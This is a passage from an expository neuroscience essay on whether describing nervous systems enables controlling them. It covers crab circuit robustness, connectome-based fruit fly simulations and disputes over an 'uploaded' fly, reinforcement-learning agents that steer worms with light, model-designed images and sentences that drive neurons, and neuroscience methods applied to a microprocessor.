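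*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 models of the pyloric circuit that had similar rhythms but different parameters. The researchers randomly changed either the strengths of the seven synapses or the 27 values that set how much current the neurons' own channels can carry. The changes ranged from slight adjustments to removing a current or doubling it. The models differed in how much change they could tolerate, but all 100 kept their rhythm better when the synapses changed than when the channels did.

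Someone who wanted to adjust the circuit without stopping its rhythm might therefore do better to target synapses. Part of that advantage may reflect the smaller number of parameters, since the researchers changed only seven synaptic values, compared with 27 values in the other case. The ranking may also not apply to other circuits, such as the leech's, where synaptic strengths largely determine when the heartbeat neurons fire.

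Neuromodulators can also make the rhythm more alike across animals. In the crabs studied by Schneider and colleagues, cutting the nerve roughly doubled the variation in the rhythm's frequency between animals. Proctolin alone, at 30 nanomolar, reduced this variation, and each added peptide reduced it further, although the total concentration stayed the same. The timing of the neurons' bursts also became more uniform. The main results held in a second group of 25 crabs.

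The proposed explanation is that crabs differ in how many receptors they have for each peptide. A crab that responds weakly to one peptide may respond strongly to another, and since the peptides activate the same channels, a mixture evens out the total effect. However, the mixtures did not reduce variation at 1 nanomolar, where the peptides barely act, or at 1,000 nanomolar, where their effects reach a maximum. They also did not make isolated LP neurons more alike, so the uniformity probably comes from interactions within the circuit.

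Modulators can restore a failing rhythm too. The gastric mill rhythm is less resistant to heat than the pyloric rhythm. *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits* found that the gastric mill rhythm became much less robust when experimenters heated only the stomatogastric ganglion and kept the ganglia that supply its modulators cool. *Neuromodulation to the Rescue* reports that additional modulatory input can compensate for such a breakdown. This form of control acts on many channels at once and does not require measuring each one separately.

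The circuit can also recover from an experimenter's intervention. According to *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness after prolonged removal*, the pyloric rhythm returns to nearly normal about 24 hours after the loss of its modulators and also regains its resistance to temperature changes. Schneider and colleagues began adding peptides only 20 to 30 minutes after cutting the nerve, so their results do not show how the same mixtures would affect a circuit that had already adapted to the loss.

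## Fruit fly models built from the wiring diagram

The crab's stomach rhythm depends on ion channel numbers and synapse strengths that wiring diagrams don't include. The brain of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has about 5,000 times as many neurons as the crab's circuit, and nobody has measured the electrical properties of most of them. Even so, two 2024 models built from the fly's wiring made many correct predictions about individual cell types. These models are the best evidence so far that describing a nervous system can lead to controlling it.

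### Detecting motion

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models the part of the fly's brain that detects movement. A fly's eye has roughly 700 to 900 small units, each of which samples one patch of the scene and has a column of neurons behind it. The columns are nearly identical, so the researchers pieced together one pattern of connections from partial maps and copied it across 721 columns. The resulting network had 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections.

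The researchers did not know the neurons' resting voltages, how quickly their voltages change or how strongly a single synapse acts. They assumed that cells of the same type share a resting voltage and a speed of voltage change, and that all synapses from one given type to another are equally strong. In the model, ten synapses between two cells therefore have twice the effect of five between another two cells of the same types. The researchers used evidence about each type's transmitters and receptors to decide whether synapses excite or inhibit. This left 734 free parameters to estimate, compared with well over a million without the connectome.

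They set these parameters by training the network on a task that this part of the brain performs. The network received videos and had to estimate the motion at each point of the image. A small second network, the decoder, computed the estimate from the activity of the simulated neurons, and the training program repeatedly adjusted both networks to reduce the error. Detecting motion requires comparing different instants, but the decoder received the activity at only one instant at a time, so the simulated neurons had to make the comparison.

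The researchers built the model without recordings of neural activity, so they could test it against 26 earlier experimental studies. They trained 50 versions and concentrated on the ten that did best at the task. Some visual neurons respond more to brightening and others to darkening. Experimenters had established this preference for 32 cell types, and the median prediction was correct for all of them. The best version got 30 right. The models also identified the T4 and T5 cells, which respond to bright and dark edges moving in particular directions, and correctly predicted that the cells feeding into them have no preferred direction.

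Both the wiring and the training contributed. Models with the full wiring but random values for the free parameters predicted preferences for brightening or darkening, but predicted direction preferences poorly. Trained models that were given only which cell types connect, and not which individual cells, predicted neural activity poorly. Treating all excitatory cells as one type and all inhibitory cells as another also gave poor results.

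The best models also made mistakes, such as predicting that a cell type called Tm4 would become more active after a flash of light, when real Tm4 cells become less active. The predictions were about how intact neurons respond to images, which is a weaker test than predicting what happens when someone disturbs the circuit.

Lappalainen and colleagues used the best version of their model to search for the video clips that would most excite a chosen neuron. For T4c, the subtype of T4 that prefers upward motion, the strongest stimulus was a dark spot followed by a bright edge moving upwards. Someone who knew only that T4 cells respond to bright edges would probably not have tried the dark spot. Experimenters could check the result by showing the same sequence to living flies.

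### Feeding and grooming

For *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons of the central brain with much simpler assumptions and no training. Each neuron follows the same rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input from other neurons. Each time a connected neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two cells if the sender is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. The input then fades over about 5 milliseconds (τ), and the voltage leaks back to rest over about 20 milliseconds (T). If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to rest. Solving the equations shows that one signal through one excitatory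 synapse raises the voltage by at most 0.043 millivolts. A resting neuron therefore fires only if signals arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at once, or through fewer synapses repeatedly.

The value 0.275 was the model's only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues chose it so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at about 80% of its maximum. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Because the researchers tuned the model to respond to sugar, the response alone is little evidence for the model. However, sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the correct wiring, and in only one of 100 after they shuffled the connection strengths at random.

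A screen of 106 cell types in the fly's feeding region provided a better test. The researchers activated each type in the model and recorded whether MN9 fired. They then used optogenetics to activate the same types in living flies and checked whether the proboscis extended. In the model, 11 types made MN9 fire, and ten of those made living flies extend the proboscis. Of the other 95 types, four also caused extension in living flies.

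The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Always predicting "no effect" would have been right 87% of the time, because only 14 types had any effect. The model's ten successes out of 11 picks are more impressive, since types picked at random would work about 13% of the time. The result also depends partly on how strongly the researchers drove the simulated cells. At 200 spikes a second instead of 50, the model made five more wrong picks.

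The model made other predictions that nobody had tested. It predicted that taste neurons called Ir94e inhibit feeding, although biologists had suggested that they help attract flies to mild salt. Experiments confirmed the prediction, as activating these neurons with light made flies less likely to extend the proboscis towards dilute sugar. The model also correctly predicted that Ir94e neurons, unlike those that detect bitter tastes, would not stop the response to strong sugar.

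The same model worked for a second behaviour, antenna cleaning. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that can trigger grooming. JO-CE makes 103 synapses onto it and JO-F makes 78. The simulation predicted that only JO-CE would strongly activate aBN1, and calcium imaging in living flies confirmed this, although a reader of the wiring diagram might expect both groups to activate it. In the model, three inhibitory neurons that receive signals from JO-F suppress aBN1, but nobody had yet tested this by silencing them in a fly.

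Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check by optogenetics, imaging and other methods, 91% agreed with experiments. Excluding the screen, in which most cell types had no effect, 84% agreed. The model was less reliable at predicting which neurons are needed for feeding. Earlier work had found five cell types that flies need to respond to sugar, and the model identified only three of them by the researchers' criterion.

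Some of the errors have likely explanations. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but the model predicted no effect. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, so it may promote feeding by lifting that neuron's inhibition. In the model, neurons are silent until something excites them, so there is no inhibition to lift. The model also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea in feeding. Disabling a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides impaired feeding, as did silencing the cell. Usnea therefore probably acts through neuropeptides, which the model omits.

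In this case researchers completed all four steps for one simple behaviour, going from a wiring diagram to a simulation, then to a short list of neurons, and then to a movement in a living animal. The last step is the weakest, because the flies were immobilised and the researchers scored a response within five seconds of switching on the light. The model also leaves out hunger, thirst and other internal states, which affect how flies respond to taste.

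### Why the fly models did better than the worm models

The signs of the connections were easier to obtain in the fly. Researchers can predict a fly neuron's transmitter from electron micrographs, and for most neurons the transmitter is a reasonable guide to the sign. Shiu and colleagues treated glutamate, which about a quarter of the neurons use, as inhibitory. When they made it excitatory instead, the model wrongly picked 16% of the ineffective cell types in the screen, up from 1%, and bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the simulation. Glutamate can have either effect in flies, so a single rule will be wrong for some connections.

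Spiking may also have helped. A neuron that fires only above a threshold does not respond to weak inputs, so small errors in connection strength often don't affect whether it fires. Most of the worm's neurons signal with graded voltages, which pass such errors on. But Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the fly's visual neurons as non-spiking, so spiking cannot be the whole explanation.

Repetition probably mattered more for the visual model. Its 64 cell types contain about 700 neurons each, and all neurons of a type share the same few parameters. The worm's 302 neurons fall into 128 classes in OpenWorm's plan, or fewer than three per class, so a modeller gains little by sharing parameters.

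Knowing the task narrowed the possibilities further. Knowing the task had not been enough to determine the circuits of the simulated worms, but Izquierdo and Beer also had to search for the signs and strengths of the synapses. Lappalainen and colleagues already had the signs and the relative strengths within each pair of cell types.

They also tested whether it helps that each neuron connects to only a few others. They built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then trained copies that started with the same connections but not their strengths. When the networks had 10% of the possible connections, the activity of matching neurons in the original and the copy had a correlation of 0.85. With 80% of the connections, the correlation fell to 0.38, because there were more unknown strengths and more ways to do the task. If the copies also received rough estimates of the strengths,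 the correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the network was.

Part of the contrast with the worm comes from differences in the tests. Randi and colleagues used their wiring-based model to predict the strength of the response in every measured pair of neurons. Shiu and colleagues mostly predicted whether a neuron would have any effect, in two well-studied circuits that run from sensation to movement in a few steps. They say that their model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, and that it will do badly in circuits with a lot of chemical signalling outside the synapses. Kyllmann and Keesey go further, arguing that simple spiking models can make predictions only about populations of cells. The result for aBN1 is a counterexample, since the fly has just one such neuron on each side of its brain.

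### One wiring diagram, several patterns of activity

The 50 versions of the visual model had the same wiring, but their T4c cells responded differently to motion. In some versions, these cells preferred upward motion, as they do in real flies. In others, they preferred downward motion or had no preference. The upward group had the lowest average error on the task, 5.297, but the downward group was close at 5.316. In the downward group, Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that inhibit T4, had swapped their preferences for brightening and darkening. Keeping only the versions that matched a recording from T4c also gave the correct preferences in Mi4 and Mi9.

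In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a theory of when models built from a wiring diagram can predict neural activity. They simulated a "teacher" network, representing the brain, and a "student" network with the same connections but without the teacher's neuron properties, such as how strongly each neuron responds to its input. They then adjusted the student until it matched recordings from some of the teacher's neurons. With only a few recorded neurons, the student predicted the activity of the rest well above chance. Students built without the teacher's wiring failed to predict this activity. The method also worked with teachers based on two real fly circuits, one that controls movement in the larva and one that tracks the adult's heading.

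A network of three neurons shows why a few recordings can be enough. Let A, B and C be their activity above or below rest. Each neuron's output is its activity multiplied by an unknown gain, a, b or c, and S is the sum of the outputs:

S = aA + bB + cC

The known wiring delivers this sum to all three neurons with strengths 1, 2 and −1:

dA/dt = −A + S

dB/dt = −B + 2S

dC/dt = −C − S

Suppose the activity starts in the proportions 1, 2 and −1. It keeps those proportions, so A = k, B = 2k and C = −k, where k is a single changing number. Substituting these values gives

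dk/dt = (a + 2b − c − 1)k

With the same wiring diagram, gains of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 make the bracket equal −0.5, and the activity fades. Gains of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 make it +0.5, and the activity grows until the neurons reach their limits. A recording of A alone is enough to tell the two cases apart, because the three unknown gains affect the activity only through a + 2b − c. After two units of time, A has fallen from 1 to 0.37 in the fading network, and the wiring then implies that B is at 0.74 and C at −0.37. Without the wiring, the recording of A would give no information about B or C.

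If a network of a thousand neurons shared a single signal in this way, the thousand unknown gains would still combine into one number, and one recording would again be enough. If the activity had several independent patterns, an experimenter would usually need to record more neurons. This agrees with Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's finding that the number of recordings needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly, how many independent patterns it contains) and not on the size of the network. Their theory also estimates which neurons to record first.

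Recordings are less informative when a neuron stays silent. Biswas and Fitzgerald (2022), in *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, consider a neuron that adds up two inputs with unknown weights w₁ and w₂ and gives no output if the total is negative. Suppose it responds with 1 when both inputs are 1, and stays silent when the first is 1 and the second is −1. The response requires that w₁ + w₂ = 1, but the silence requires only that w₁ − w₂ be at most zero. The weights could be 0.5 and 0.5, 0 and 1, or −1 and 2. The second input excites the neuron in every solution, while the first may excite it, inhibit it or have no connection to it.

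Matching the activity of an intact network also does not guarantee correct predictions about interventions. In the three-neuron example, gains of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 give the same activity in all three neurons as gains of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, because a + 2b − c is 0.5 for both. If an experimenter silences C, the combination becomes a + 2b. This is 1.5 in the first network, so the activity grows, but 0.9 in the second, so the activity still fades. To predict the effect of silencing C, the experimenter would need a measurement that separates the gains, such as a recording made while stimulating one neuron.

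### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

The fly models used so far have no bodies. To simulate a moving animal, researchers often connect a brain model to a body model through an additional network trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that the result can be misleading. They connected a simulation of the nematode's 302 neurons to a simulated fly, and the fly walked realistically.

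The body had 148 sensors that measured the angles of its legs and trunk and how those angles were changing. Brunton and colleagues fed these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random mixtures, regardless of what each neuron senses in a worm. The activity spread through the worm's connections to its 140 motor neurons. A decoder then converted the motor neurons' activity into forces at 42 points in the fly's six legs. It was trained with rewards for moving the legs like those of real walking flies.

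The worm's connections never changed, so all the learning took place in the decoder. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm. The decoder needs only a varied set of signals to mix, an arrangement known as reservoir computing. Suppose the activity of one neuron follows sin t and that of another follows cos t. A decoder can produce a rhythm with any timing φ by weighting the two:

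cos φ · sin t + sin φ · cos t = sin(t + φ)

Two weights per leg could give each of the six legs its own timing, whatever the two neurons do in a worm. The worm's circuit does not have to generate the rhythm, because it receives rhythmic signals from the moving legs.

Brunton and colleagues did not run a random network for comparison. In eLife's published reviews of *The digital sphinx*, one reviewer asked them to do so, and also to test shuffled worm connections and another simple system in place of the worm. Another reviewer questioned whether the model is as meaningless as its makers say, because worms and flies both move rhythmically and the worm's circuit might supply a real rhythm that the decoder adapts to legs. That reviewer suspected that the worm's wiring would do worse at tasks such as visual navigation, and asked how researchers could recognise a meaningless model if they had not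 built it to be meaningless.

The models of Lappalainen and Shiu hold up fairly well against this criticism. Lappalainen and colleagues also trained a decoder, but it could not detect motion by itself. They also compared the activity of individual cell types with real recordings. Shiu and colleagues trained nothing, and shuffling the connections ruined their model's response to sugar. Realistic movement alone is much weaker evidence, because a good enough decoder can produce it from many different networks.

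In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller structured like the whole fly connectome to move a simulated fly body. It needed less training experience than controllers with other structures. This suggests that the fly's wiring is a good starting point for learning to move, but it does not show that the simulated neurons do the same jobs as the real ones.

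### The "uploaded" fly

Brunton and colleagues published their work in response to Eon Systems, a San Francisco company. In March 2026 its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and eats. According to Futurism, he attributed these behaviours to the emulated brain's own circuits. Eon's chief executive then called the result an upload in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) and claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the fly. This is probably the share of Shiu and colleagues' predictions that agreed with experiments. Those predictions came from a model without a body, and many concerned individual neurons, so the figure does not measure how accurately the virtual fly behaves.

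Two days later the company published a much more cautious technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain was the model by Shiu and colleagues, and Shiu now works at Eon. The body was NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation with controllers already trained to walk by imitating real flies. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed sensory signals to the brain model and read the activity of a few descending neurons, which normally carry commands out of the brain. DNa01 and DNa02 steered the fly, and oDN1 set its forward speed. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons.

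The team chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affected the body. It also simulated the visual system using the model by Lappalainen and colleagues, but called the resulting activity somewhat "decorative" because it had little influence on behaviour. Eon compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let someone predict the car's motion without simulating the engine. It acknowledges that the results do not prove structure alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour.

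*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay in the newsletter Preserving Hope, argues that the brain model did far less than the video suggests. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord, turn commands from the brain into leg movements, but Eon simulated none of them. The essay points out that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the connectome and made the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

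The brain model's part in the demonstration had some experimental support, because experiments done before the video had confirmed that the model links sugar to feeding and touch on the antennae to grooming. The video adds no new test of the wiring. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model, says that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agrees, saying in the same article that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly". Eon could test how much the connectome contributes by giving the same body a brain with shuffled connections and checking which behaviours remain.

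## Steering nervous systems without a complete description

Controlling a nervous system does not always require a complete description of it. Experimenters have guided worms to chosen targets and driven neurons in monkeys to unusually high activity while knowing little about most of the connections involved.

### Steering a worm through one pair of neurons

In *Controlling Interneuron Activity in Caenorhabditis Elegans to Evoke Chemotactic Behaviour* (2012), Kocabas, Shen and colleagues made worms follow a pattern of light by exciting a single pair of neurons. They first had to work out which neurons to excite and when. In the wiring diagram, most of the head neurons that sense chemicals or temperature connect to one or more of three pairs of interneurons, AIY, AIZ and AIB. Ablations and other experiments had shown that worms need about 14 pairs of neurons, including these three, to navigate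 to food.

To find the timing, the researchers studied the odour that reaches a worm's nose as its head swings from side to side. If the odour has a strength of 5 on the left and 3 on the right, the signal has a constant part of 4 and a part that swings between +1 and −1 with the head. The swinging part is large when the worm crawls across the gradient and disappears when it crawls straight up the gradient. The researchers then delivered each part separately. When they blew odour at a worm only while its head was bent to one side, it gradually turned to that side. Constant odour made it reverse less often but did not turn it.

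Light on AIY had the same two effects, while light on AIB changed only how often the worm reversed. Exciting AIY whenever a worm's head swings left therefore turns the worm left.

The researchers first tried to guide worms in this way by projecting a fixed gradient of light, but the worms did not follow it. AIY lies about 0.15 millimetres behind the nose, a distance a worm crawls in about a second, so the light on AIY lagged behind the movement of the head. Since a worm on agar takes about four seconds to complete a bending cycle, the lag is roughly a quarter of a cycle. AIY would reach the brightest point when the head was already back near the middle of its swing, so the light would not bias the worm toward either side. When the researchers instead set the brightness by the position of the nose, 94% of the worms moved up the gradient. The worms also changed course when the researchers suddenly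 rotated the gradient.

Kocabas and colleagues knew where the neuron AIY sits in the wiring, what two patterns of activity in it do, and how far it lies behind the nose. They did not need to know the strengths of the synapses between AIY and the muscles, which Izquierdo and Beer could not determine in their models of steering. They did need to time the light correctly, because the same light on the same cells did not steer the worm when the timing was wrong.

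### Learning when to switch on a light

In *Discovering neural policies to drive behaviour by integrating deep reinforcement learning agents*, Li, Kreiman and Ramanathan (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a program, called an agent, to work out from recordings when to shine a light on a worm. Each worm crawled in an arena four centimetres across, and the lamp lit all of it. Genetic modification determined which of the worm's neurons responded to the light. The agent could only switch the light on or off.

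A camera took three pictures a second. From each picture, software calculated six numbers: the worm's two coordinates relative to the target, and the sine and cosine of both the body's direction and the head's angle to the body. Sines and cosines avoid a false jump when an angle passes from 359 degrees to 0. For each decision, the agent received the numbers from the last 15 pictures, or five seconds, for a total of 90 numbers.

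The reward for a decision was the progress the worm made over the next five seconds:

reward = distance to target now − distance to target five seconds later

The reward was the number of millimetres by which the worm got closer to the target, before the researchers rescaled the values. A worm that went from 12 millimetres away to 11.4 earned 0.6, and one that moved 0.6 millimetres further away earned −0.6. Inside a small circle around the target, the reward was a fixed bonus instead. The agent's training favoured choices that led to the largest total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less.

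Agents that learn video games can need thousands of hours of play. A good simulation of the worm could have provided that much practice, but none existed, so Li and colleagues recorded five hours of behaviour for each genetic strain, using a new worm about every 20 minutes. The light had a 10% chance of being on in any given second, so each strain provided about 1,800 seconds of light. During training, the researchers randomly shifted and rotated the worms' tracks so that they could reuse each recording with many imaginary targets. The same leftward crawl could count as progress towards one target and movement away from another.

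Training was unstable. Agents trained on the same recordings learned quite different strategies, and their performance sometimes dropped suddenly. The researchers therefore combined 20 agents, or 30 for the three hardest strains, into an ensemble. Each agent gave a probability that the light should be on, and the light came on if the average was at least 0.5. Averaging cancelled many of the agents' errors. The researchers also trained several ensembles for each strain and chose one after inspecting plots of their strategies, so the process still involved human judgement.

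### Results in six strains

In the first strain, only AIY responded to the light. These worms got much closer to the target when the ensemble controlled the light than when it stayed off or flashed at random. The ensemble did as well as the human rule based on the work of Kocabas and colleagues, with ten worms in each group. The two strategies were similar, but the human rule emphasized turning the worm in the correct direction more than the ensemble did.

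The agents also succeeded in four of the other five strains, for which no human steering rule existed. In one of these, light excited a smell neuron called AWC. Kocabas and colleagues had already shown that well-timed stimulation of AWC makes worms turn, so a person might have devised a rule for that strain. Rules for the other three would have been harder to devise. Light inhibited eight types of neuron in one strain and excited two types in another, according to the supplement to Li and colleagues' article. In the third, light inhibited every neuron in the body. These worms froze and then moved more than usual, and the agents used the burst of movement to bring them closer to the target.

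Controlling the worms then helped the researchers explain what the neurons do, because they could study the agents' strategies for clues. Light excited one neuron in the AWC strain and inhibited many in the strain with eight inhibited neuron types, yet the strategies for the two strains were very similar. When the researchers swapped agents between the three best strains, the similarity of the strategies predicted most of the variation in how close the worms came to the target (r² = 0.86). The agents trained on AWC steered the strain with eight inhibited types better than that strain's own agents did, possibly because AWC worms respond more strongly to light and so provided clearer training data.

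The method still depended on earlier knowledge. Li and colleagues chose strains that had responded to light in an initial screen and gave the agents measurements that biologists already knew were relevant to the worm's movement. But they did not need to describe how signals travel from the light-sensitive neurons to the muscles.

They also tested the three best strains in conditions that were not part of the agents' training. They scattered 12 pieces of paper between the worm and a patch of food and set the food as the target. With the agents, 11 of 20 AIY worms and 13 of 20 AWC worms reached the food within 20 minutes, compared with no AIY worms and two AWC worms without the agents. In the strain with eight inhibited types, only two of 20 worms reached the food with the agents, and none did without them.

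The agents had no information about the obstacles, so the worms found their own way round them. In another test, the researchers set the target half a centimetre from the food, and eight of ten worms in both the AIY and AWC strains still reached the food. Harvard MCB's *AI Agents Help Worms Find Food by Integrating with Their Nervous Systems*, an account by the research team, explains that worms could override the agent when they sensed food nearby. The override helps if the experimenter wants the worm to eat, but an experimenter who wanted it to stay at the target would have lost control of it.

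### Images that drive chosen neurons

In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo of MIT used an artificial neural network to control neurons in V4, an area in the middle of the visual system. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* reports that researchers had trained the network to recognise objects in more than a million images. They had not built it from a map of V4. The team showed the same images to animals and to the network, then matched each recorded neuron to a part of the network that responded similarly. They did this for five to 40 neurons at a time, although V4 contains millions.

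The network could then predict a neuron's response to an image that the animal had never seen. The researchers used these predictions to create images that should drive a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. These images did not look like natural objects, but on average the neurons were about 40% more active in response to them than to natural images. The team also tried to excite one neuron while keeping its neighbours quiet, and for most neurons tested, the neighbours' activity rose only a little.

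Predictions were nearly 90% accurate for natural images but only about 54% accurate for the synthetic ones, which were unlike the images used to train the network. The method still worked because it only needed to find some images with strong effects, not predict every response precisely. DiCarlo concluded, "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful".

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, found images that strongly activate a neuron without using a model of the neuron. A program generated images, and an algorithm varied those that made the neuron fire most. The evolved images made neurons fire more strongly than large numbers of natural images did.

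In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) ran such searches with two image generators, one for textures and one for realistic objects. Across 154 sessions in two monkeys, the texture search significantly raised the chosen neuron's firing 74% of the time and the object search 55% of the time. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, textures worked in all ten sessions and objects in none. A neuron may therefore seem impossible to drive only because the experimenter is using the wrong kind of image.

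In one session, the two searches arrived at a brown curved surface and a bird on grass, which made the same site fire about equally. Wang and Ponce compared the images and found that they shared small local features, such as the curved edge of the bird's neck. Someone who had found only the bird might have concluded that the site detects birds, because finding an image that makes a site fire does not reveal which part of the image the site responds to.

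### Sentences and electrical stimulation

Similar methods work on brain areas in people. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, scanned five people reading 1,000 sentences. They then fitted a model that predicts the response of the brain's language areas from the internal activity of GPT2-XL, a language model. They used these predictions to search about 1.8 million sentences for 250 that should produce the strongest responses and 250 that should produce the weakest. The first group included "Turin loves me not, nor will." and the second "We were sitting on the couch."

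In three new people, the first group of sentences produced responses 85.7% higher than ordinary sentences did, and the second group 97.5% lower. When the researchers showed the sentences in blocks to four other people, the differences kept the same direction but shrank to 12.9% and 56.6%. The researchers also tried altering sentences step by step instead of choosing existing ones. This raised responses by 57% but failed to lower them, probably because many of the altered sentences resembled lists of words, which the model had not been trained on.

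Changing an animal's choices is harder. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025) tried to bias monkeys' choices between two pictures, using an artificial network to select where to stimulate the visual cortex electrically and which images to show during stimulation. In the first experiment, the network predicted fairly well which combinations of site and image would have larger effects (r = 0.58 in one monkey and 0.53 in the other), but overall the monkeys' choices did not shift significantly. In the second, one monkey's choices did shift, but the network no longer predicted which combinations worked best (r = 0.09).

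The first experiment therefore achieved some prediction but no control. In the second, Mehrer and colleagues gained some control without predicting the effect at each site. They did not test randomly chosen sites and images, so other combinations might also have shifted the monkey's choices. They could not repeat the second experiment in the other monkey because the signals from its implant had deteriorated.

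### What feedback can replace

All these methods need a measurable target, such as a distance or a firing rate. They also need an input that affects the target and enough trials to learn how it does so. Feedback from each trial then replaces some of the knowledge that a description would provide.

A simple example shows how much it can replace. Suppose a response y depends on an input u through

y = ku + d

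and the experimenter knows neither k nor d. After each trial, the experimenter measures the error, which is the desired response minus y, and adds half of it to u. Substituting the new input into the equation gives

new error = (1 − k/2) × old error

If k is 1, the error halves with every trial. If k is 3, the error also halves but changes sign each time. The value of d makes no difference. The experimenter can therefore reach the target without knowing the strength of the effect, as long as the effect is not too large. But if k is −1, every correction increases the error by half, and if k is 0, the corrections have no effect.

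Li and colleagues saw something like a sign error when they used the AIY agents on AWC worms. Light makes AIY worms mostly go forwards and AWC worms mostly reverse. The AIY agents tended to drive AWC worms away from the target, and these worms got no closer than 1.48 centimetres on average, compared with 0.28 centimetres for AIY worms. The agents still received the worm's position three times a second, but they did not correct the mistake because their strategy was fixed after training. Agents learn from the random flashes during training whether light makes a worm go forwards or reverse.

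Trials are much easier to run in some systems than in others. Wang and Ponce could show an image every quarter of a second. Once Tuckute and colleagues had fitted their model to the first five people's scans, they could search 1.8 million sentences without scanning anyone else. Electrical stimulation takes longer and depends on implants that deteriorate, so a model that narrows the search would be useful.

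### Failures and side effects

The agents failed to steer one of the six strains of worm, in which light excited motor neurons along the belly. These worms came no closer to the target than worms left alone. The light evidently affected them, since the strain had passed the initial screen. The failure does not show whether more training would have helped or whether no sequence of flashes could have worked. Control theory can in principle distinguish these possibilities, but only with a good enough model of the circuit.

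Successful control also provides little information about side effects. The agents were rewarded only for distance, so their training did not discourage harming the worm. In the strain where light inhibited every neuron, the researchers limited the light themselves to one-second pulses with four-second rests, which they could do because they already knew it might be toxic. Similarly, Bashivan and his colleagues could keep neighbouring neurons quiet only if they were recording from them, and the images may have affected many other cells in V4.

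According to Scientific American's *Scientists Make ‘Cyborg Worms’ with a Brain Guided by AI*, Li's team is exploring whether reinforcement learning can adjust the voltage and timing of deep-brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. A reward based only on tremor would not reflect changes in speech or mood. Before the trials begin, a map of where the stimulated cells send their signals could help doctors decide what else to measure, even if the map were far too incomplete to simulate the brain.

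## Artificial systems described in full: a microprocessor and small trained networks

Researchers can blame missing measurements when a model of an animal fails, but not when a model of a computer chip or a small trained network does, because they can know every part and connection of the chip or network.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check their results against the known design. Another team had already dissolved the chip's packaging in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections of 3,510 transistors. Each transistor is a tiny electrical switch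 that follows the same simple rule, so this map was enough to build an exact simulator. The simulator computes the voltage on every wire and runs the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

The chip's equivalent of an ablation experiment was forcing one transistor permanently on and checking whether each of three games still drew its first picture. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors. It stopped all three games for another 1,560, two games for 200, and only one game for 186.

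None of those 186 transistors is specialised for a game, so calling some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading. Suppose a faulty transistor stops the chip's adder from carrying a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth. The chip then gets 8 + 8 wrong and 1 + 2 right. A game that needs 8 + 8 before it draws a picture will fail, while a game that needs only 1 + 2 will start normally. The transistor is part of the adder, and its apparent link to one game depends on which sums each game does early on. The same fault may have quite different effects in a fourth game.

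Other methods also gave misleading results. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test of which regions influence which correctly found that the registers, which store numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, which collects the results of sums. But in Pitfall, the test failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers. A method that condensed all the activity into six signals picked out the chip's clock, but Jonas and Kording recognised it only because they already had a list of 25 important signals to compare it with.

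"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" concluded that standard neuroscience methods find real structure in a chip but do not reveal how it processes information. An engineering student learns that transistors form logic gates, that gates form adders and registers, and that these carry out instructions. None of the analyses recovered that hierarchy. The researchers already had complete data on the chip, so collecting more would not have helped.

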